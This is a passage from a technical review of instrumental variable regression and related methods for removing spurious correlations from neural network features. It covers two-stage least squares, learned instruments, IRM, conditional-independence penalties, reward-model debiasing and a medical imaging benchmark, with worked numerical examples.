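*Outcome-Aware Spectral Feature Learning for Instrumental Variable Regression* (Meunier, Wornbard and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by letting the labels influence which features the networks learn. It adds a term, weighted by δ, that favours functions of the instrument Z that predict the label. Setting δ to zero gives the method of Sun and colleagues. The added term should not reintroduce the confounder, apart from sampling noise, because it predicts the label only from Z, which is unrelated to the confounder. In theory, a single learned feature can recover a function that depends almost entirely on the fiftieth spectral feature,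 whereas Sun and colleagues' method would need fifty. But the error bound grows as σ shrinks, so the instrument still has to move that feature appreciably.

They argue that the hearts are a good case, and a small δ reduced the error there by about 20% on average. They then designed a harder test with pictures of ellipses, in which the label depended approximately on the ellipse's orientation. Spectral features learned without the labels did much worse than deep feature IV on this test, but with a larger δ, the method matched deep feature IV or did slightly better. The results depend on choosing δ well, and no choice would help if the average label did not vary with the instrument, because the added term would then have nothing to predict.

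### Does training find the best solution?

These error bounds assume that training has found good features. This is not a concern when both stages are linear, because each has a formula for its exact solution. But a neural network can get stuck at a poor solution. Having two stages makes training harder, because the first stage's best solution changes whenever the second stage changes the features.

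*Towards a Unified Analysis of Neural Networks in Nonparametric Instrumental Variable Regression* (Chen, Nitanda and colleagues, 2025) gives the first proof that a neural version of two-stage least squares can reach the global optimum. It cites an earlier result by Kim and coauthors (2025), who showed that deep feature IV achieves the best possible error rate for a broad class of functions if both stages reach their global optima, but did not show that any algorithm reaches them.

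Chen and colleagues do this for two-layer networks, which they train by gradient descent with added noise. Their algorithm combines the stages into one problem, with a penalty when the first stage is not at its optimum. A larger penalty keeps the combined problem closer to the original but makes it harder to solve. On a reinforcement learning benchmark, the algorithm matched or outperformed deep feature IV, and its training was more stable.

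The proof does not cover the deep networks that people use for images. The 2026 paper on spectral features also leaves open whether training a deep network comes close to minimizing its objective. The theory now explains fairly well what good features would achieve, but it does not guarantee that training on photographs finds them.

### One objective instead of two stages

Some methods skip the first stage and search for f directly, by solving

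min over f, max over g, of E[(Y − f(X)) g(Z)].

Training adjusts g to detect any pattern in the instrument Z that predicts the errors of f, and adjusts f to remove that pattern, much like the critic and predictor in the method of Bai and colleagues. If f(x) = bx and the errors must be uncorrelated with Z, the solution is b = Cov(Z, Y)/Cov(Z, X), the 2SLS slope. Meunier and colleagues show that one common version of this approach gives exactly the same answer as two-stage regression when both use the same fixed features.

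Kim, Lee and Ro (2023), in *Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network*, apply such an objective to adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes chosen to make a classifier fail. Their input is the network's features for the altered image, and their instrument is the difference between those features and the features of the original. They use the resulting "causal features" as an extra training target. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this raised one network's accuracy under a strong attack by 0.6 to 3.2 percentage points, depending on the defence it was added to. The evidence that the instrument is valid is weaker. To support exclusion, they report that the difference alone gives 0% accuracy. But with ten equally common classes, an uninformative input would give about 10%, so 0% suggests that the difference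 points reliably away from the correct label, as an attack is designed to make it do.

### Compressing the inputs first

An analyst with thousands of pixels and four instruments may prefer to compress each image to four numbers and then run ordinary 2SLS. This satisfies the rank condition if the instruments move the four numbers independently. Common compression tools are principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the inputs vary most, and autoencoders, networks trained to rebuild an input from a short summary of it.

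*Learning Treatment Representations for Downstream Instrumental Variable Regression* (Lin, Lan and Syrgkanis, 2025) shows that replacing an image with a learned summary can invalidate the instruments. If the summary omits something that the instrument changes and that affects the label, the instrument affects the label through a path that bypasses the summary. This violates exclusion, even if the instrument was valid for the full image.

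For example, let

X₁ = Z + 3U, X₂ = Z + W and Y = X₁ − 2X₂ + U,

where Z, U and W are independent with variance 1. X₁ has variance 10 and X₂ has variance 2, so PCA with one component keeps a direction very close to X₁. If the analyst simply keeps X₁, the 2SLS slope is

Cov(Z, Y)/Cov(Z, X₁) = (1 − 2)/1 = −1.

The true effect of X₁ is +1, so even the sign of the estimate is wrong. The omitted input X₂ gives the instrument a direct effect of −2, which 2SLS attributes to X₁.

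The linear remedy is to let the instruments choose the summary:

1. Regress every input on the instruments.
2. Find the directions in which the fitted inputs vary.
3. Keep only the part of each input that lies in those directions.
4. Run 2SLS with this summary as the input.

In the example, Z moves both inputs equally, so the summary is their average, D = (X₁ + X₂)/2. The 2SLS slope is again −1, but it can now be interpreted correctly, since raising both inputs by 1 lowers the label by 1. The analyst still learns nothing about the effect of X₁ alone.

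Compression keeps the instrument valid for the regression that follows, but it does not remove spurious dependence by itself. The summary still contains the confounder, since D includes 1.5U.

For curved relationships, Lin and colleagues train an autoencoder whose summary has two parts. The first part should be a linear function of the instruments plus a remainder that is independent of them, and the second should hold everything else in the image and be independent of both the instruments and the first part. They prove that a perfect solution recovers the quantities the instruments move, up to an invertible linear transformation. The proof requires that the two parts together determine the image exactly, and that the instruments move the quantities in the first part linearly and in enough independent directions.

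Their experiments test whether the analyst can use the result to raise the label. After compression and 2SLS, they shift each summary in the direction that 2SLS estimates will raise the label most, rebuild the input, and calculate how much the true label changes. The table shows the average increase over 30 runs of a simulation with a quadratic relationship between the summary and the inputs.

| Method of compression | Independent noise | Correlated confounders | Confounders and other noise correlated |
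|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Identifiable variational autoencoder | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Linear, guided by instruments | 3.51 | 3.47 | 3.57 |
| Autoencoder, guided by instruments | 5.77 | 6.53 | 4.91 |

The guided methods did far better on average, although the guided autoencoder's results varied widely, with standard deviations between 4 and 6. The identifiable variational autoencoder in the third row also receives the instruments but gained almost nothing, so access to the instruments is not enough. The summary also seems to need to preserve the variation that the instruments cause. When the true relationships were linear, the guided methods had a smaller advantage over PCA. With 500 inputs and independent noise, the two were nearly equal, at 1.04 and 1.01.

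In another test, the inputs were coloured digits and the label was the total brightness of the colour, which depended on two instruments and two hidden confounders. With 10,000 images, rebuilding the images with an ordinary autoencoder lowered the label by 0.51, and the largest shift brought it back only to 0.47 below its original value. The autoencoder had used its summary to encode the shape of the digit, which has no effect on the label. With the guided autoencoder, the same shift raised the label to 1.10 above its original value. The penalty that pushes the two parts of the summary to be independent was less useful than the theory implies. On the full dataset, a version without it did slightly better, at 1.13 compared with 1.05.

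None of these experiments tested a classifier on new data, so they provide little evidence about accuracy under dataset shift. The failure they demonstrate could still affect any frozen network. Features trained to predict labels would probably keep more of the information relevant to the labels than PCA does, but a network that had learned to rely on pasture might discard some visual cues of the cow. An instrument that affected those cues would then be invalid for the remaining features.

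### Recovering a hidden input

*Recovering Causal Features for Instrumental Variable Regression with Contrastive Learning* (2025) addresses a similar problem, in which the variable that affects the label is hidden and the analyst sees only a complicated transformation of it, such as an image. The paper proves that contrastive learning, which trains a network by comparing matching and non-matching examples, can recover the hidden variable up to an affine transformation (a linear transformation plus a constant).

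This is enough for 2SLS. If D is the hidden variable and the network recovers 2D + 3, the second stage halves the slope and adjusts the intercept, so the predictions do not change. The paper tests the recovered variable with 2SLS and the control-function method, and also under distribution shift.

The proof requires the hidden variable to be linearly related to the instrument. This is plausible if the instrument is a dial that an experimenter turns, but harder to justify if it is a hospital or a camera location. The method recovers only an input, so the user must also supply a valid instrument.

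### Learning the instrument from data

In earlier attempts to learn an instrument from images, such as those by Cao and colleagues and Nie and colleagues, it was hard to make the instrument independent of an unrecorded confounder. Dean, Fields and colleagues (2026) study the problem in a more general setting in *Towards causal effect estimation with learned instrument representations*, and openly acknowledge the difficulty. They use X for whether a patient receives the treatment, Y for the outcome, and W for everything else recorded about the patient.

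The best argument offered for the approach is an example from hospitals. Some doctors prescribe a treatment more readily than others, and which doctor a patient sees may be more or less a matter of chance. The doctor's identity would then be a good instrument. Even if nobody recorded it, it might leave traces in the timing of visits, the choice of tests and the wording of notes.

Their model, ZNet, splits W into an instrument part and a confounder part. It trains them to meet four conditions:

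- The instrument part predicts the treatment.
- The confounder part, together with the treatment, predicts the outcome.
- The two parts are unrelated to each other.
- The instrument part is unrelated to the residual Y − E[Y|W, X].

The last condition is a poor substitute for independence from the hidden confounder. By definition, this residual averages zero for every combination of W and X, so it is uncorrelated with any function of W, whether or not that function is a valid instrument. Even a noisy record of the confounder would pass the check. Dean and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions are not equivalent to the real instrument conditions. Most methods of this kind assume that the hidden confounder does not affect W.

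The tests of ZNet used 180 datasets that combined real patient records with simulated treatments and outcomes. With DeepIV as the second stage, ZNet's average error in the treatment effect was 41.2% of the true effect, compared with 44.2% for a network that ignored hidden confounding. Each figure had a standard error of about three percentage points, so the improvement could easily be due to chance. On the 40 datasets that had hidden confounding but no ready-made instrument, the errors were 56.6% for ZNet and 61.9% for the other network, with standard errors of nine or ten points. With deep feature IV as the second stage, ZNet did worse than the network that ignored confounding, with errors of 54.4% on all 180 datasets and 77.3% on those 40.

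A further test used 35,463 electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, with simulated treatments and outcomes. Age and sex were the hidden confounders. ZNet with DeepIV had an error of 12.6%, compared with 66.5% for ordinary least squares, but the improvement may come partly from replacing a linear regression with a neural network, not just from the learned instrument. The learned instrument was also invalid, because its correlations with the two hidden confounders were 0.25 and −0.15. Dean and colleagues could calculate these correlations only because they had hidden the confounders themselves. In a real study, the analyst could check only the instrument's correlation with the residual, which was 0.002 on the training data and would have made the instrument look valid.

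*Instrumental Variable Representation Learning under Confounded Covariates* (2025) allows hidden confounders to be correlated with W, as they are in the electrocardiograms. Its method, CoCoIV, uses latent variable models, which explain the recorded data through unrecorded quantities, to separate an instrument from everything else in W. This setting is more realistic, but a model can separate the two only if its assumptions about how they produce the data are right. Dean and colleagues warn that without a real instrument in the data, a learned one is not guaranteed to be valid, and that "any empirical success should be viewed cautiously".

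## How can one tell whether it worked, and how does it compare with other methods?

Dean and colleagues tested a learned instrument on electrocardiograms. It passed the only check available on real data, even though it was correlated with both hidden confounders. Other checks have similar gaps because each tests a particular assumption, so an instrument or adjustment can pass one and still be wrong in another way.

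### Checks on an instrument

The first-stage F statistic measures only relevance. In the airline example, a complete record of large conferences would predict fares well and so have a high F, even though conferences are the confounder.

With several inputs, the analyst has to check both that each input has a high F-statistic and that the whole matrix of first-stage coefficients satisfies the rank condition.

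An analyst with more instruments than inputs can also check whether the instruments agree. Suppose that

X = Z₁ + Z₂ + U and Y = X + c₁Z₁ + c₂Z₂ + 2U + e,

where c₁ and c₂ are direct effects that violate exclusion. Using Z₁ alone gives a slope of 1 + c₁, and using Z₂ alone gives 1 + c₂. If c₁ is 0 and c₂ is 0.5, the two slopes are 1 and 1.5, so with enough data the analyst can tell that something is wrong, but not which instrument is at fault. If both direct effects are 0.5, both slopes are 1.5 and the instruments agree on the wrong answer.

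The usual test, called the Sargan test, regresses the 2SLS residuals on all the instruments and multiplies the share of variance explained by the number of examples. If every instrument is valid and the error variance is constant, the result follows a chi-squared distribution, with one degree of freedom for each surplus instrument. The test is informative only if at least as many instruments as inputs are valid, which is a strong assumption when the instruments have a common source. All 178 instruments in the schooling study used quarter of birth, so a link between season of birth and family income could affect them all.

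Two valid instruments will also give different slopes if f is curved and one moves low values of X while the other moves high values. Comparing instruments this way is rarely possible for a network layer with 512 features, because it requires more than 512 instruments.

### Why exclusion cannot be proved

With one instrument, the data determine only the sum β + c/π, so a direct effect can pass for a larger slope. Adding instruments does not remove this problem. Suppose that each instrument's direct effect is d times its first-stage coefficient. The combined direct effect is then d(X − v), where v is the part of X that the instruments do not explain, and

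Y = βX + d(X − v) + ε = (β + d)X + (ε − dv).

The new error, ε − dv, is unrelated to the instruments, as a valid error would be. A slope of β + d with no direct effects therefore fits the data exactly as well as a slope of β with direct effects. A test can detect some violations of exclusion but can never rule them all out.

The coefficient on Z in a regression of Y on both X and Z does not show whether Z is a valid instrument. In the earlier example, X = Z + U and Y = X + 2U + e, so cases with the same X but different Z must also differ in U. Substituting U = X − Z gives Y = 3X − 2Z + e, so Z gets a coefficient of −2 even though it is valid. If Z also had a direct effect of 2 on Y, it would be invalid, but the result would be Y = 3X + e and its coefficient would be zero.

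Since the data cannot settle this question, the analyst has to argue from knowledge of how the instrument works. The analyst can still test whether the instrument does anything by replacing it with random values and seeing how much of the result remains. Bound and colleagues did this for quarters of birth, and Bai and colleagues did it for hospitals.

### Are the predictions independent of the confounder?

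If the confounder was recorded, an analyst can check whether the predictions are unrelated to it among test cases with the same label, as they should be after a successful subtraction. Chaibub Neto, Tummalacherla and colleagues (2019) developed this kind of check in *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders* to replace an earlier one based on restricted permutations.

Chaibub Neto and colleagues show that the earlier check overstates the confounder's contribution. The check shuffles the labels only among people with the same value of the confounder, such as the same age. This preserves the link between age and diagnosis but breaks any other link between features and diagnosis, so the remaining performance seems to come from age. In the example with age and severity, the spurious covariance is 0.24, but shuffling within age groups leaves 0.42, which is also the amount that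 residualisation removes.

Their replacement is to work out from the causal graph which pairs of variables should be related, then test those pairs in the data. The expected relationships depend on the adjustment method. For example, matching selects patients so that the ill and the healthy have similar ages, which should make age unrelated to diagnosis. But the features still contain information about age, so predictions may still vary with age among people with the same diagnosis.

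The method was applied to random forests that detected Parkinson's disease from smartphone data. Matching produced the expected pattern. Weighting the patients to balance their ages appeared to work, judging by correlations, but a test for non-linear association suggested that age and diagnosis were still related. Residualisation failed because the resulting predictions depended on age among people with the same diagnosis.

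The failed check doesn't show that the forest had learned the original age signal. Chaibub Neto later pointed out that residualisation creates this dependence even when it works as designed, and concluded that the check makes no sense for residualised data.

The check has a good theoretical basis for subtraction. In *DISCO*, Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger (2025) prove that when the label causes the input, none of the association between label and prediction comes through the unwanted variables if the predictions are independent of all of them given the label. The proof assumes a record of every variable that creates a non-causal path between label and input.

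This check can mislead in several ways. A model that gives every case the same prediction passes it, so the analyst also has to look at accuracy. A partial correlation can miss a curved relationship. And if the input causes the label, the best predictor can fail the check. In the earlier example where age affects the label only through the input, the best prediction of Y is X itself, yet X and C have a partial correlation of 0.5 given Y.

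### Test sets with a different correlation

The most direct test of robustness is to measure accuracy on data in which the confounder and the label are less strongly associated, or associated in the opposite direction. This test needs no causal graph and can reveal a failure whatever its cause, but it covers only the change the tester made. For example, a model that passes a test for dependence on the patient's sex may still depend on the scanner.

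Reversing the correlation in the test set is the harshest check for a shortcut, but a method can score well on it by overcorrecting, as residualisation did in the age example. Checking for stable performance across several test sets is therefore safer than relying on the reversed set alone.

### Back-to-back regression

Before correcting for anything, an analyst may want to know which recorded variables affect the inputs. This is difficult when the variables are correlated with each other. The documentation of Unfold, software for analysing brain recordings, gives the example of someone making large and small eye movements while looking at pictures of cats and dogs. If large movements were more common with dogs, a model that predicted "dog" from the recording might be detecting the movements.

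Back-to-back regression, introduced by King, Charton and colleagues (2020), in *Discriminating the Influence of Correlated Factors from Multivariate Observations*, chains two linear regressions:

1. On half of the data, regress each candidate cause on all the observations.
2. On the other half, use these regressions to predict each candidate from the observations, then regress each prediction on all the true candidates together.
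3. For each candidate, keep the coefficient that links its prediction to its own true value.

Suppose that A₁ and A₂ have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and that only A₁ affects the observation, so X = A₁ + noise, where the noise also has variance 1. The first regression predicts A₂ as 0.4X, which equals 0.4A₁ plus noise. This prediction has a correlation of 0.57 with A₂, which might be mistaken for evidence that A₂ influences X. When the second regression includes both A₁ and A₂, A₂ gets a coefficient of 0. For A₁, the first regression predicts 0.5X, and the second gives A₁ a coefficient of 0.5.

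The 0.5 differs from the causal effect of 1 because it also reflects the amount of noise in the observation. The two halves of the data need to be separate because the first regression fits some noise, which would otherwise make irrelevant candidates look influential.

King and colleagues prove that the method's estimates converge to the right values as the data grow (consistency). In this example, the zero for A₂ depends on the relationships being linear, the candidates affecting the observations and not the reverse, the noise being unrelated to the candidates, and no candidate being an exact combination of the others. The list of candidates must also include every real cause that is correlated with a candidate. If nobody had recorded A₁, A₂ would get a coefficient of 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 despite having no effect.

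In simulations with correlated factors and observations, back-to-back regression identified the causes better than least squares, canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares. King and colleagues also applied it to brain recordings of 102 people reading. Long words tend to be rare, but word length is known to affect the brain's response early and word frequency late. The method separated these two effects better than standard techniques did.

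Back-to-back regression could help an analyst decide which variables to include in the first stage. It could also show whether subtraction had removed the landscape's linear effect on a network's features, provided the animal was among the candidate variables. Unlike the two-stage methods described so far, it does not produce a cleaned input or a classifier.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) as their own answer to the problem of cows and camels. It needs no record of the confounder, but the training data must come from at least two known environments in which the spurious correlation differs in strength. The practical version minimises

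Σ [Rₑ(f) + λ(slope of Rₑ(wf) at w = 1)²],

where the sum runs over the environments, Rₑ is the average loss in environment e, f gives the model's scores, and w multiplies all of them. The penalty is zero when no environment's loss could be reduced by slightly stretching or shrinking the scores.

Suppose a shortcut agrees with the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. The best score for a model that uses only the shortcut is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 in the first environment and ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 in the second. Training on the pooled data gives 1.39, which is too high for the first and too low for the second, so the penalty is positive. For a real signal that is correct 80% of the time in both environments, the best score is 1.39 in each, so the penalty is zero.

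Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested IRM on three text tasks, which were judging whether book reviews were helpful, sorting news by topic, and telling thrillers from romances by their plots. In each task they created a shortcut in three ways, through an effect of the label, a hidden confounder or selection. They trained a linear classifier on the fixed features of a language model, using two environments, and reversed the shortcut in the test data. Across all nine combinations of task and shortcut, IRM was 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points less accurate than ordinary training on data like the training data, and 6.9 to 58.1 points more accurate on the reversed data.

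These conditions favoured IRM because the environments were designed to differ in the strength of the shortcut. Grunenwald and colleagues cite earlier studies that found little or no benefit when the environments were existing sources, such as different genres of text. If the shortcut is equally strong in every environment, IRM does not penalise a model for using it. The relationship between the real signal and the label must also be the same in every environment. This requirement resembles exclusion, since the environment must not change the label by some other route, and it may be equally hard to verify. In the film task, where the genre causes the text, the proportions of thrillers and romances also had to stay the same across environments.

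### Penalties for conditional dependence

A penalty can also enforce the condition that Chaibub Neto's check tests. CIRCE, from Pogodin, Deka and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning*, requires a record of the unwanted attribute C for the training data but not for new cases. It begins with a regression of its own:

1. On held-out data, regress functions of C on the label.
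2. Subtract the predictions, leaving the part of each function that the label does not explain.
3. Train the network to predict the label, with a penalty on any covariance between its features and these residuals, including how that covariance varies with the label.

With a sufficiently rich set of functions, the penalty is zero if and only if the features are independent of C given the label. In the linear version of the age example, the first step leaves the residual C − 0.6Y. Its covariance is 0.26 with the raw symptom, −0.19 with the residualised symptom, and 0 with the counterfactual symptom. CIRCE and subtraction therefore have the same goal.

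CIRCE and subtraction satisfy the condition differently, because CIRCE cannot use the age of a new patient. With only one symptom, the only multiple of it that satisfies the condition is zero, so a strong penalty would make the model guess the mean. Its error would be 1, compared with 0.58 for subtraction. With many features, the network may be able to learn combinations in which the effects of age cancel out.

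Pogodin and colleagues simulated 10,000 examples and measured how much the predictions varied when only the attribute changed. In the simplest case, CIRCE reduced this variance from 0.180 to less than 0.000001, while the mean squared error on data like the training data rose from 0.0002 to 0.197. Two competing penalties raised the error by almost the same amount. One of them, HSCIC, must repeat some of its regressions for every batch of training examples, whereas CIRCE does its single regression in advance.

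The image tests were harder. In one, a network had to find a shape's vertical position when its horizontal position was a shortcut. CIRCE did best when that shortcut was non-linear. A penalty based on the linear residual of the attribute did poorly there because the residual was uncorrelated with the shortcut, and linear subtraction can fail for much the same reason. In another test, a network had to estimate the camera angle of a face when the direction of the light was a shortcut, and CIRCE had a small advantage over HSCIC.

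Kavak and colleagues later ran similar tests and found no clear difference between CIRCE, HSCIC and their own penalty, DISCO, on the shapes or the faces. In a third test, with three-dimensional images and five unwanted attributes, CIRCE performed poorly and DISCO did slightly better than HSCIC. The case for penalising conditional dependence seems stronger than the case for any one of these penalties.

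### Causal effect regularisation

The methods above treat an attribute as either wanted or unwanted. Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023), in *Causal Effect Regularization*, instead estimate how much each attribute affects the label, then train the classifier to respond by that amount. Their method, AutoACER, needs a list of recorded attributes and a way to produce versions of an input with one attribute changed. For each attribute, the penalty is the average of

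(change in the prediction − estimated effect on the label)².

Suppose changing grass to sand moves the predicted probability of "cow" by 0.4. If the estimated effect of that change is zero, the penalty is 0.16. If the estimate is wrongly 0.3, the penalty trains the classifier to keep most of its reliance on the background.

Kumar and colleagues analyze a simplified linear classifier with separate features for real and spurious attributes. The penalty on each feature's weight is inversely proportional to the attribute's estimated effect, so an effect of 0.05 gives a penalty ten times as strong as an effect of 0.5. They prove that this classifier can reject the spurious attributes as long as the estimates rank the attributes correctly, even if the estimated sizes are wrong. In tests on simulated text, altered digits and real tweets, AutoACER reduced dependence on spurious attributes more than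 earlier methods did, with similar or better accuracy. Its advantage was greatest when the spurious correlation was strong.

The approach fits tasks where people label an input by looking at it, one of the cases in which Kumar and colleagues show that the effects can be estimated. It does not fit tasks where the label causes the image, because then neither the animal's shape nor the grass would have any effect on the label.

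### Inferring the latent causes

A reward model, trained on human preferences to score a language model's answers, may learn to favour long or flattering ones. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a two-stage remedy. The first stage uses variational inference to infer hidden variables that could have produced the text. The second trains the reward model only on the variables unrelated to the bias.

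The main version requires a recorded stand-in for the bias, such as answer length. Ng and colleagues prove that the unbiased variables can be recovered, up to an invertible transformation, if the hidden variables and the text determine each other and the stand-in has enough influence on the biased variables. Two different values of the stand-in can be enough.

The method keeps the largest set of hidden variables that are independent of length. Like residualisation, it removes marginal dependence on length, which can discard useful information. If thorough answers are better and tend to be longer, thoroughness is not independent of length, so the reward model loses it.

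A second theorem covers the case where nobody has recorded the bias but several people have rated the answers. If one rater relies on variables 1 to 4 and another on variables 3 to 5, the method keeps 3 and 4. It assumes that every rater uses all the legitimate variables and that no bias is common to them all. If every rater preferred long answers, the method would treat length as legitimate. Ng and colleagues report more robust reward models on simulated data and real text, using the version with a recorded stand-in for the bias.

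### A benchmark on medical images

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) is the most useful recent comparison on images. Müller and Berens selected training data so that a confounder matched the label in 95% of images. In chest X-rays, the label was fluid around the lungs and the confounder was the patient's sex. In retinal scans, the label was drusen (small deposits) and the confounder was an artificial image distortion. They also used handwritten digits, with stroke thickness as the confounder.

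Most of the methods split the network's features into one group for the disease and another for the confounder, then penalise dependence between the groups. Rebalancing instead repeats images of the rarer combinations during training. The table shows the AUC, as a percentage, on test sets where the correlation was reversed. It also shows how accurately a simple classifier could recover the confounder from the disease features on balanced test sets, where 50% is chance.

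| Method | X-rays, reversed | Sex recovered | Retina, reversed | Distortion recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 46 | 85 | 74 | 84 |
| Rebalancing | 84 | 67 | 90 | 80 |
| Adversarial training | 64 | 69 | 93 | 76 |
| Distance correlation | 49 | 76 | 88 | 77 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 85 | 54 | 98 | 55 |
| Mutual information | 85 | 52 | 97 | 53 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy and rebalancing | 77 | 60 | 93 | 96 |

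Rebalancing alone accounts for nearly all of the improvement on the X-rays. Without it, penalising distance correlation barely helped, possibly because the penalty is marginal. When disease and sex match in 95% of images, good features for one are bound to correlate with good features for the other, so a marginal penalty conflicts with the task until rebalancing breaks the association. But penalising mutual information, which is also marginal, worked well without rebalancing, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

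The last row shows why accuracy and leakage need separate checks. On the retina scans, the AUC was 93% under a reversed correlation, but the distortion could still be identified from the disease features 96% of the time. The penalty seems to be at fault because, as Müller and Berens define it, it compares the distributions of the two groups of features. Two identical groups would therefore incur essentially no penalty despite being completely dependent. The final classifier may largely ignore the leaked information, but retraining it on the same features could make it rely on the shortcut again.

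The benefit of these methods also depends on the strength of the training correlation. On the digits, no method was much better than ordinary training until the confounder matched the label in more than 85% of images. At 98%, the best methods raised the AUC by 25 to 30 points. None of the test sets was built to reproduce the training correlation, so the benchmark does not measure the accuracy that these methods usually lose on unshifted data.

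### How two-stage regression compares

Müller and Berens did not test a two-stage regression, and the tests of CIRCE and DISCO did not include one either. There appears to be no published test that directly compares 2SLS or Chaibub Neto's subtraction with IRM, CIRCE, causal effect regularisation and latent-variable methods. The closest evidence is Chaibub Neto's comparison of subtraction with balancing on coloured digits. Subtraction did better under the largest shifts, but it also used the recorded colour of each test image.

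A small calculation gives some idea of what to expect. Suppose that the label causes the inputs, with

X₁ = Y + C + V₁ and X₂ = C + V₂,

where every variable on the right has variance 1, and V₁ and V₂ are independent noise. X₁ could be a symptom that also depends on age, and X₂ a feature that reflects only age. The correlation between Y and C is 0.6 in training. For IRM, the training data come from two environments with correlations of 0.4 and 0.8. The table shows the mean squared error of the best linear predictor under each method, with CIRCE and IRM at full strength.

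| Method | Must be recorded | Correlation 0.6 | Correlation 0 | Correlation −0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | Nothing extra | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Subtraction | C, in training and for new cases | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rebalancing | C, in training | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| CIRCE | C, in training | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IRM | The environment, in training | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

CIRCE and IRM produce the same predictor, (X₁ − X₂)/3, in which the effects of C cancel exactly. It is as stable as subtraction but less accurate, because it uses X₂ as a substitute for C and the noise in X₂ gets into the predictions, while subtraction uses the true value of C for each new case.

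If C is unavailable for new cases, rebalancing is the better choice unless the correlation falls below about −0.28. Rebalancing cancels only part of C, so it adds less noise. This fits its strong results in the medical benchmark, though a linear example with two features is a rough guide to how a neural network behaves.

2SLS would have an error of 1 in every column, even with a valid instrument for both inputs, because the inputs have no effect on the label. In a task where the input causes the label, 2SLS could recover the structural function, while the condition that CIRCE enforces could rule out the best predictor. A fair comparison would therefore need at least two kinds of data, one for each causal direction.
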